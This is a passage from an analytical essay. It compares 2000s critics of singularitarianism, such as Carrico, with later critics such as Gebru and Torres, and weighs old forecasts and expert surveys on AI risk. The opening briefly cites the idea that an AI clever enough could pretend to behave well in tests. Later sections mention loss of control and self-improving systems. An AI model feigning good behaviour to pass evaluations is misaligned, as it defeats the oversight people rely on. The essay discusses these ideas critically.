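Carrico had also demanded a definition, but he wanted it before he would discuss whether a superintelligence was possible, whereas Gebru and Torres want one before anybody builds the machine. Their argument is better because it still applies if the machine works, but they state it too strongly. A tester can check a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon, and admit that others may remain. Incomplete testing is still useful, though how useful depends on what the system can do. Many people in AI safety would accept the underlying worry, since Yudkowsky had argued long before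 that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a machine clever enough to pretend.

### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, was the main reply to the TESCREAL concept. Brennan thought the acronym useful for one purpose, which was identifying assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will kill people. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. Similarly, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would first notice how much they agreed about elections and free speech.

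Brennan complained that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared premises, as if everyone who accepted one of the seven ideologies accepted them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Globaia similarly cautions in its digest that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and says that the paper is about what drives the race to AGI. If that is right, Brennan's objection counts more against Torres's popular articles than against the paper.

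They also disagree about the role of arithmetic. At the Truthdig event, Torres cited an estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible future people and compared it with the 1.3 billion now living in severe poverty. That is about 8 × 10⁴⁸ future people for each poor person, so someone who counts everyone equally will give the poor almost no weight. Brennan answered that almost nobody makes decisions by such sums. People who worry about AI mostly expect it well before 2100 and think it could kill people now alive. Philosophers usually treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to escape, and large funders in effective altruism divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within thirty years would worry about it whatever they thought of longtermism.

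Brennan is right about most of the people who now fear AI, but dismisses the philosophy too quickly. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" contains the multiplication, so Torres did not invent it. If two donors agree on every forecast but count future people differently, they can still disagree about whether to buy malaria nets or reduce a small risk of extinction.

Brennan also objected to Torres's call for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", replying that for most of history about half of all children died before they were 15, while 96 per cent now survive, and that many disabled people would die without ventilators and other machines. This is a strong objection to ending innovation in general, but it does not apply to the narrower proposal that researchers should build AI for defined tasks.

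### Torres before and after

Torres is the clearest personal link between the two generations of critics. In a 2023 interview by R. U. Sirius, a former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+*, Torres recalled discovering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacking it in their second published paper. Torres then came to think that the technologies were inevitable, so it was better to join the transhumanists and help the project go well (Sirius 2023, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*).

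Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, set out this position on the website of Hughes's IEET. The essay gives three arguments against the idea that technology brings progress:

- **Anthropology.** People before the invention of farming seem to have lived fairly healthy, equal and leisurely lives, so more technology has not reliably meant more well-being.
- **History.** Technology solves many problems that earlier technology caused. A filter that removes toxins from drinking water is useful, but our distant ancestors had clean water without it.
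- **The future.** By Bostrom's count, the number of ways in which civilisation could end had risen from about one to about 23 since the Second World War, and most of the worst involved machines that nobody had built yet.

One weakness of the last argument, which Torres partly admitted in a note, is that defences may grow along with the dangers. Counting types of disaster also does little to show how probable any of them is.

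Torres nonetheless endorsed transhumanism. To Torres, giving up a whole field of technology seemed "entirely implausible", and the transhumanists had the best of the remaining plans. Torres described this position as pessimism in theory and optimism in practice, and compared it to one that Carrico had taken in a blog post, which Torres linked to.

That link shows that Torres knew at least some of Carrico's work by December 2009, fourteen years before TESCREAL. But Torres cited Carrico while arguing for a movement that Carrico thought nobody should join, so Torres had not adopted Carrico's main conclusion at that point.

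Torres went on to work on existential risk for years, and remembered conversations about how hard it was to interest people like Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher on neural networks, in superintelligence. At the Truthdig event, Gebru asked how Torres had got out of longtermism, and Torres gave three reasons. They had begun to read scholars who were not white men, and found the techno-utopian vision impoverished by comparison. They had studied population ethics and decided that longtermism's philosophical foundations were too weak to justify its influence. They had also read about utopian movements that turned violent, and concluded that people who expect paradise may excuse almost anything that leads there. Torres did not mention Carrico or any other early critic of the singularitarians.

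Such memories are often incomplete, and people can forget where an idea came from, but the 2009 essay suggests a simpler account. Torres already believed that advanced technology was making catastrophe more likely, and still believed it when calling for innovation to stop. By then Torres no longer believed that stopping was impossible, and could have changed their mind about that without Carrico's influence.

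Torres knew of the technoprogressives. When Sirius objected that many transhumanists were liberals or leftists, Torres agreed and said that Hughes had been somewhat influential, but much less so than Bostrom. This is a fair reason to focus on Bostrom when explaining who shaped the AI companies, but not when writing a history of transhumanism.

Gebru came to the subject differently. She told the same Truthdig audience that she had disliked effective altruism since someone described it to her more than ten years earlier, because its followers seemed to think about people in the abstract. Later, an acquaintance returned from an effective altruism conference and said Peter Thiel had told attendees to work on AI. The acquaintance explained that even a minute chance of extinction mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous,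 but she could ignore it because such people were then on the fringe of her field. She decided to write about them once they were helping to fund and start its largest companies.

Gebru, whose interest was in eugenics, proposed the paper. She read Goertzel's 2007 book on AGI and his writing on cosmism for it, and said she read such things only when she absolutely had to. She had therefore reached her main objection from what she saw around her, and then looked for its history in the enthusiasts' own books. Neither she nor Torres credited an earlier critic when they explained how the paper came about.

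### From Carrico's blog to Cegłowski and O'Neil

Carrico could also have influenced later critics indirectly, through other writers. In January 2016, just after Marvin Minsky's death, Carrico addressed a series of tweets to Corey Pein, a journalist critical of Silicon Valley, and David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture. Carrico argued that the main effect of talk about artificial intelligence had been to belittle the intelligence of living beings, and that Minsky had used a mechanical idea of intelligence to justify opposition to democracy. The tweets show that Carrico hoped to reach Pein and Golumbia, but not what either of them took from him.

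Later critics could easily have met Carrico's ideas in boundary 2 online, a journal of criticism for which Golumbia co-edited a special issue on extremism. The journal published Carrico's *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, which compared the hope of building a new mind with the hope of contacting one from another world. Golumbia's special issue included *Left Behind*, an essay by Roberts and Hogan about rich men who prepare for disaster and dream of leaving the Earth. Sarah Roberts was already known for studying the hidden workers who remove disturbing material from social media, one of the central subjects of AI ethics. The shared journal is a plausible route for Carrico's ideas, but it doesn't establish that later critics drew on them.

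Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, presented similar objections to a much larger audience in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. His text, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), begins with physicists in 1945 who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He considered that a legitimate concern that they could investigate by calculation, but he thought the fear of superintelligence rested on many unwarranted assumptions.

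One of these was that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. In his example, Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. Carrico had asked how many dimensions intelligence has, so the objection was at least nine years old. People do get cats into carriers, by methods the cat cannot foresee, so the example shows only that intelligence does not guarantee success at every task.

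Cegłowski also called the belief "Religion 2.0", in which people build the God they hope will make them immortal. Boing Boing (2016) quoted him as saying that someone committed to superintelligence must consider AI research more important than malaria, starving children, war or global warming. He contrasted these priorities with the poverty around him in California. He thought the pressing questions about machine learning concerned how people use it to exploit one another. This brought Carrico's complaint close to the one that AI ethicists would make a few years later.

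Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk again nearly ten years later, repeating his remark that AI risk was "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Gray (2017) separated the question of whether the core idea was right from the talk's broader implications and answered each in turn. Tarleton and Utilitarian had asked Carrico for the same separation in 2007. The repetition suggests that the two sides were not learning much from the earlier debate, and perhaps did not know about it.

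In 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil came closer than anyone before her to describing the later camps. In "Know Thy Futurist", an essay for Boston Review, she sorted people by whether they believed in the singularity and whether the future worried them. Those who expected a singularity and feared it correspond roughly to the AI safety camp. She put herself among those who doubted it but worried about what algorithms were already doing, roughly the AI ethics camp. The blogger Scott Alexander replied with a defence, "In Favor of Futurism Being About the Future". O'Neil was describing groups she could already see, so her essay was not a prediction either. Her authority came from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, her 2016 book about scoring software, rather than from the old arguments about transhumanism.

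### Common reading

Both generations could have drawn on the same scholars of science and technology, who had been making the underlying arguments since before the singularitarians existed. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines can have politics built into them. One of his examples was a tomato harvester that favoured large growers over small farmers and farm workers, although nobody had plotted against them. In 1988 Donna Haraway criticised scientists who write as if they saw the world from nowhere in particular. N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), asked how people had come to think of information as separable from the body, and discussed Moravec's plan for copying minds into machines.

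Someone who had read these three could have learned from them, without reading Carrico, that technology is political, that claims to speak for all of humanity deserve suspicion, and that intelligence depends on bodies. Carrico had certainly read some of this literature. The syllabus that Carrico (2016) posted for a course on "biopunk" fiction assigns an essay by Haraway on the politics of bodies and "Eugenics: The Second Wave", by the art collective Critical Art Ensemble.

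Like Carrico, Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into a first and a second wave. Of the wording they share, this comes closest to suggesting that they borrowed from Carrico, but a common source is at least as likely, since critics of genetic engineering had been warning about a new eugenics for decades.

Carrico also made part of the eugenics argument, as well as using the phrase. On the same page, he criticised a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky described meeting chief executives and hedge-fund traders at a private conference. Yudkowsky had found them cleverer and happier than other people, and "more alive", though he admitted that the sample was very selective and called the world "hideously unfair". Carrico objected that this dismissed the intelligence and rich lives of everyone else, and feared where such contempt might lead. He noted that one of Yudkowsky's readers had brought up Charles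 Murray and *The Bell Curve*. Seven years later, Torres used longtermists' citations of Murray to make a similar point. The two could easily have noticed the connection independently, since the material was public and Murray was notorious.

Other critics took different routes. Ali reached the connection between race and apocalyptic AI in 2019 through Geraci's work on religion. Torres told Sirius that the writer Douglas Rushkoff's phrase "the mindset" and the right-wing commentator Richard Hanania's "tech right" described much the same culture as TESCREAL. People with such different politics probably described the culture in similar terms because they were looking at the same people. Newer writers can start from Gebru and Torres. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes its account of AI safety's roots from them and combines it with the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the "Man" of Western thought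 leaves out Black people.

The evidence therefore suggests that the later critics mostly did not get their objections from the earlier ones. Torres is a partial exception, having read Carrico, but the evidence does not show that Torres's objections came from Carrico.

### Old objections and new ones

The table compares the main objections. "Largely absent" means that an objection plays no real part in the main early texts by Carrico, Hughes, Hibbard, Lanier and Nordmann.

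| Objection | In the 2000s | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in superintelligence resembles a religion | Carrico, Hughes | Cegłowski, Gebru and Torres |
| Intelligence is not a single quantity | Carrico | Cegłowski |
| The talk helps people who are already powerful | Carrico | Gebru and Torres |
| It takes attention from present problems | Carrico, Nordmann | Cegłowski, Gebru |
| A speculative future becomes a duty today | Nordmann | *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* |
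| A great enough future could excuse anything | jfehlinger, on Carrico's blog | Torres |
| The project descends from eugenics | Mostly against human enhancement | Gebru and Torres, against AGI |
| Nobody can test an undefined system for safety | Carrico wanted a definition, for another reason | Gebru and Torres |
| Training data are biased | Largely absent | Bender, Gebru and colleagues |
| AI depends on hidden, badly paid labour | Largely absent | Gebru |
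| Products fail more often for some races and sexes | Largely absent | Buolamwini and Gebru |

The closest match is with Nordmann's example of ageing, in which doubters end up complicit in murder. Nobody he quoted had gone quite that far, but in 2023 Andreessen made that argument about AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his claims that slowing AI down "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Nordmann had anticipated a rather extreme argument, but Andreessen was using it to attack caution, so the example belongs to the accelerationists' dispute with everyone else, not the one between AI ethics and AI safety.

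The criticism that a vast future could be used to excuse anything changed because the movement it targeted changed. In the interview with Sirius, Torres agreed that transhumanists at first thought mainly about their own chances of living for ever, and said that they came to care about the size of the future during the 2000s. Carrico's readers knew and argued about "Astronomical Waste", but no large movement was then spending money based on such reasoning.

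The last three rows matter most for the history of AI ethics. They need some qualification, since Carrico wrote a vast number of blog posts and Lanier had complained about credit-rating software in 2000. Lanier also argued later, in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), that translation programs depend on the work of human translators who are not paid for it. But in the 2000s neither he nor the others measured how a deployed system treated different groups, or asked who labelled its data.

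The later critics had little opportunity to draw on the earlier ones. The AI that people were discussing in 2007 was mostly imaginary, and the earlier critics concentrated on what its promoters promised. At the Truthdig event, Gebru could cite Kenyan workers who had filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. Her objection depends on facts about an existing product's supply chain, which she could not have learned from reading Carrico.

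Researchers also studied biased software independently of the singularity debate. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", which distinguished between designers' prejudices, faults in a program's technical design, and problems that appear once people use it in a new setting. They wrote about ordinary systems, such as airline reservations, four years before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

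## Whether superintelligence was hype

Two days before posting *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico called the singularitarians' estimates of likelihood and timing mostly "a line of hype". Calling something hype can mean that a technology cannot do what its promoters say, or that the promoters overstate their evidence because this brings them money or attention. Either can be true without the other. Carrico accused the singularitarians of both, though he declined to say whether they were selling their story "earnestly or cynically".

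### Six milestones from 2007

In the comments on *Still More on Superlativity*, Utilitarian asked which technical developments would justify a substantial effort on AI timelines and safety, and suggested six. jfehlinger quoted the first four and agreed that they would be "pretty interesting developments". He skipped the fifth, a simulated mouse brain, and asked whether Utilitarian was serious about the sixth, agreement among most computer scientists that human-level AI was five years away. Utilitarian explained that it was deliberately absurd, because waiting for such agreement would leave no time for the slower kinds of preparation.

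| Milestone | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Translation better than 90 per cent of human translators | Plausible for widely used languages, but hard to confirm |
| Recognising objects better than people do | Yes for labelling photographs, no for seeing in general |
| Proofs of major open problems that people can understand | Yes for the proofs, partly for the understanding |
| Planning and starting all of a patient's treatment, including surgery | No, though machines can do parts of it |
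| A simulated mouse brain that controls a mouse's body convincingly | No |
| A theory of intelligence, built into a system that most computer scientists expect to match people in every field within five years | No |

Machines passed a version of the object test first. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a neural network trained to label photographs, with five guesses per photograph from 1,000 categories. It failed on 4.94 per cent of the photographs, compared with 5.1 per cent for a person who had practised for the same test. But labelling photographs is only a small part of seeing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of them correctly on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

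The most impressive results are in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find it. In November another OpenAI proof settled the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts had counted this among the two big open problems in optimisation. Computers checked both proofs.

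Utilitarian had asked for proofs that people could understand, but a computer check can assure a mathematician that a theorem is true without explaining why. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, stressed this difference. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

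Still, specialists can evidently follow at least some of the proofs, though the rest of the profession may take much longer. In October OpenAI released a proof that a version of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts accepted it the following month, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

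Translation is harder to score because the milestone compares a machine with a whole population of translators. Contests usually compare it with other machines and one or a few hired professionals, so they cannot show what share of translators it outperforms. Kocmi and colleagues (2025), who organise the field's main annual contest, also warned against relying on automatic scores. Languages with far less text to learn from, such as Dhivehi, are much harder cases than French.

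In medicine, machines have managed separate parts of the task. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best version of a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases. Doctors averaged 20 per cent, but they had to work without books or colleagues. *SRT-H* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that, without human help, clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders removed from pigs. A system that took charge of a living patient from diagnosis to recovery would need to do far more than both systems combined.

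Neuroscientists are even further from simulating a mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The map covers roughly a five-hundredth of the brain and is not a working simulation. The sixth milestone failed as a measure of progress, because companies built very capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of data, without first having an accepted theory of intelligence.

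Utilitarian had asked whether any one of the six developments would justify serious work. On a generous reading of jfehlinger's reply, the photograph test met that condition in 2015, though on a stricter reading he had agreed only that it would be interesting. The 2026 proofs make that distinction much harder to maintain. Anyone who thought in 2007 that AI would never do original intellectual work of the highest order was wrong.

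### What the singularitarians got wrong

The singularitarians' forecasts were often worse than their critics'. A commenter in the October thread quoted Ben Goertzel's estimate that it would take $5 million to create the singularity by developing his Novamente system. Utilitarian thought such statements were self-deception, salesmanship or both, and gave Novamente well under a 1 per cent chance of becoming the core of a human-level AI. GPT-4 was not AGI, but Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that it had cost more than $100 million to train, more than twenty times Goertzel's figure.

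Others thought building AGI might take even less. Writing from memory, the same commenter described a 2004 mailing-list post in which an associate of the Singularity Institute reproached himself for having almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI. The commenter was struck that nobody on the list seemed to find the remark outrageous. No amateur has built AGI. Nick Tarleton's more moderate expectation, that a few skilled people with modest resources would soon be able to do it, has not come true so far either.

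Some of the predicted dates have already passed. Yudkowsky's early target of 2010 came and went without result, as did 2017, the end of the ten years in which Peter Voss expected human-made minds. Vinge's thirty years for superhuman intelligence ran out in 2023, though he had said he would be surprised only if it arrived after 2030. That later date has not yet passed, and neither has Kurzweil's deadline of 2030 for human-level machines. Bailey, reporting from the 2007 summit, gave 2050 as the latest date under discussion.

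The singularitarians were also mostly wrong about how AI would be built. jfehlinger, following Hubert Dreyfus, criticized programs built from facts and rules, which philosophers call "good old-fashioned AI". He believed the machine the singularitarians hoped to make safe was of this kind and would "never happen at all". He found Kurzweil's hope of simulating a nervous system less implausible.

He was right about the old method, since today's leading systems are neural networks. But these networks only loosely resemble a brain, and the faithful brain simulation that jfehlinger found more believable has made much less progress. The old method is also still in use. Programs that check mathematical proofs apply explicit rules to symbols, so mathematics in 2026 draws on both approaches.

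Dreyfus was more careful than the phrase "never happen at all" suggests. In a passage that jfehlinger copied into the thread, he said that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, but he called it a degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Such a programme begins with impressive results in a limited area but stalls when researchers try to extend it, and they leave once a better approach appears. Neural networks have done well by this standard, since researchers have extended them from labelling photographs to translation, programming and mathematics. They may stall too, but Dreyfus's argument gives no particular reason to expect it.

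The change of method undermined Yudkowsky's plan to check a Friendly AI by inspecting its design, because a neural network's goals, if it has any, lie somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody wrote. But his warning about researchers who accumulate methods without understanding the result describes the following twenty years fairly well.

Utilitarian, who evidently took superintelligence seriously without believing the movement's publicity, made better forecasts than either jfehlinger or the movement's leaders. In the September thread, Utilitarian thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would build human-level AI within ten years, but could not rule out a well-funded project succeeding within a few decades. Utilitarian named Google and Microsoft as organisations that might gather the necessary talent. Google became one of the leading developers, and Microsoft became OpenAI's largest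 backer.

### The survey that Utilitarian wanted

Utilitarian had offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early one. The median respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would arrive by some point between 2040 and 2050, and 90 per cent odds that it would arrive by 2075. Respondents also saw about a one in three chance that it would turn out badly for humanity. Bostrom was hardly neutral, but these estimates were much higher than Carrico's "close to zero".

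Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the largest later survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The respondents' combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50 per cent date at 2060.

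These answers were not very consistent. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the 50 per cent date was 2116, which is 69 years after the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Some respondents may have been thinking about laws, customers or the cost of robots, but more likely many had no settled view and their answers depended on how the question was framed.

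Near-term forecasts might show whom to trust, since anyone can soon check them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the 2025 results slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Brian Wang had advised Richard Jones to find the forecasters with a good record, and this comparison gave little reason to prefer either group. Forecasters can also agree on next year's test scores while disagreeing about whether the tests measure anything important.

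A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute may be the closest thing to the survey Utilitarian had in mind. The panel regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round, which included a question about what might block AGI before 2040. Most AI researchers in 2007 would have found such a question very odd.

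Their worries have also changed. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. They wrote that many such researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, because it will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. This is a version of Good's 1965 argument. A year later, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported that AI pioneers and executives were publicly warning of an "intelligence explosion". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

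Survey results vary. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reported on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The two results are compatible, since people may want to slow AI down because of fraud, unemployment or cyberattacks rather than existential risk. But it would be wrong to say that AI researchers as a body now agree with Yudkowsky.

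### The "5 per cent risk"

Carrico had mocked the 5 per cent risk that singularitarians cited to justify their appeals for money. In 2023, researchers given one version of the extinction question estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 per cent, from 1,321 answers. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers.

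The survey results do not show that the singularitarians were right, because they are guesses, however many researchers contribute to them. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5 per cent for extinction caused by AI in any way, and 10 per cent for extinction because humans failed to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the medians are clearly not precise.

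The wording of a question can have a much larger effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier study by the same institute. When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of other unlikely events, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People who think in percentages seem reluctant to go much below 1 per cent, and an answer of 5 per cent may often mean only that they think extinction is unlikely but can't rule it out.

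The survey's results may also depend on who chose to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the surveyors had invited about 20,000 researchers, so only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. A public event on AI risk is an extreme case of selection, because people who are not worried about the subject are less likely to attend. Before one such event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of extinction or disempowerment of 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure.

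Carrico was right that nobody had derived the 5 per cent from anything, and nobody has since. But he was wrong to treat it as peculiar to one small group asking for donations. By 2023, half of the researchers who answered a survey put the danger at least that high, including many who had nothing to sell and no connection with the movement. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, since some of them may have picked up the idea from Bostrom or the newspapers. Yet it refutes jfehlinger's complaint that only believers found the possibility credible.

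The figure also matters because the bar for action was low. Yudkowsky once wrote that if the chance of badly made AI wiping everyone out was under 1 per cent, he would drop the subject and work on other neglected dangers. Chalmers's request for a hundred thinkers also assumed only a 1 per cent chance. A researcher who really believes in a 5 per cent risk therefore has more than enough reason to support both Yudkowsky's work and Chalmers's request. But it is hard to tell from a survey which respondents believe in that risk and which would write "1 in 15 million" on a different form, and so lack that reason.

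Some of the people closest to the technology now give higher figures and earlier dates. In September 2026, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware) reported that a safety researcher at Anthropic had given that estimate for the next ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), published the same week, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers know the systems far better than a typical survey respondent, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

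### The remaining sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the blog AI Snake Oil, accept that AI is improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Someone has to turn a capable model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the jobs, which took about forty years. On this view, models could suddenly become much more capable without causing sudden changes elsewhere.

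Unusually, they also made testable predictions. They doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought humans were already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

Their prediction about forecasting barely holds. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite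 acting against one's own interests, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasiveness.

The comparison with electricity is sound for hospitals and schools, but much less so for the AI companies themselves, which need no persuading to use their own products and can change how they work in a week. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of those companies wrote that the leading firms believe they "could be close to automating AI research". If they are right, the speed of the next stage will depend on experiments and computing power, and slow adoption by customers will not limit it much.

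Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are more dismissive. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing label for a collection of different technologies, and regard those who promise paradise and those who fear extinction as believers in the same story. Their advice to ask what a product automates, and who benefits, is useful to anyone deciding whether to buy it. Their account of language models as machines for producing plausible text is much less convincing now. A plausible but false proof fails a computer check, and no one could find a correct proof of a famous conjecture just by stringing likely words together. Bender can still maintain that the machine understands nothing, but then understanding is less necessary for difficult intellectual work than her readers might have supposed.

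Better evidence for the sceptics comes from ordinary office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own business and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

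Epoch AI's test covered one small organisation, and the companies had stronger unreleased models, but the result is consistent with the milestones. The models do best where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof, and worse where someone has to judge what is worth doing. A machine that proves famous theorems but would not pass probation at a research group is not yet a superintelligence, and nobody in the 2007 threads expected to see such a machine along the way.

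### Exaggeration for gain

The artist and scholar Dejan Grba makes the second charge of hype most directly. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he argues that the AI industry has built "a thriving culture of overstating and overpromising", and that vague terms like "superintelligence" help sustain it. He adds that institutes studying AI's dangers spread the same speculation, and that this suits the companies.

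Grba is less reliable on the speculation itself. He objects to Bostrom that software with a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom claimed only that power is useful for almost any purpose. Grba comes close to conceding the practical danger when he discusses Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who shares Bostrom's worry. Grba finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems they cannot adequately control.

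His remark about the industry is easier to support, even in the area where AI has done best. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and, as Retraction Watch reported, withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Readers who have learned to distrust such announcements can easily go too far and assume that there is nothing behind them.

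The same critics often suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, denied this when he resigned in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften their language in public to sound sensible. If he is right, those executives are understating the danger they believe in.

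Coxon is one witness, and he can speak only to what his colleagues believe. They could be sincere and still be wrong, and a sincere warning may still impress investors. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for the means to slow their own industry down, which is an unlikely way to promote it. Carrico never settled whether his opponents were earnest or cynical. The engineers of 2026 were more likely earnest than cynical, though their employers' press releases deserve about as much trust as Goertzel's $5 million.

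## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In October 2007 Carrico accused the singularitarians of hoping to shift budgets away from more urgent needs. He did so directly in one post and through parody in another, both in the same week as *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* He wrote the parody in reply to Roko, the blogger who had also criticised Jones.

Roko had compared transhumanists to the lookout in a ship's crow's nest. If the lookout reports AGI on the horizon, there is a good chance the report is wrong, but the crew should take it seriously and start making contingency plans. The lookout is right to shout even when probably mistaken, because changing course needlessly would delay the ship by only a few minutes, while hitting an iceberg could sink it.

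Roko's comparison of transhumanists to a ship's lookout is a fair defence of contingency plans, which were all he asked for. It does not give those who watch for danger a right to set society's direction or take its resources. Carrico disliked the comparison because it put transhumanists above everyone else, and he thought that talk of urgent danger gave people an excuse to bypass democracy. Roko also wrote that faster change was reducing how far ahead anyone could see, which is a reason to keep watching for danger but also to trust the people watching less.

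### Professor Zed's fog

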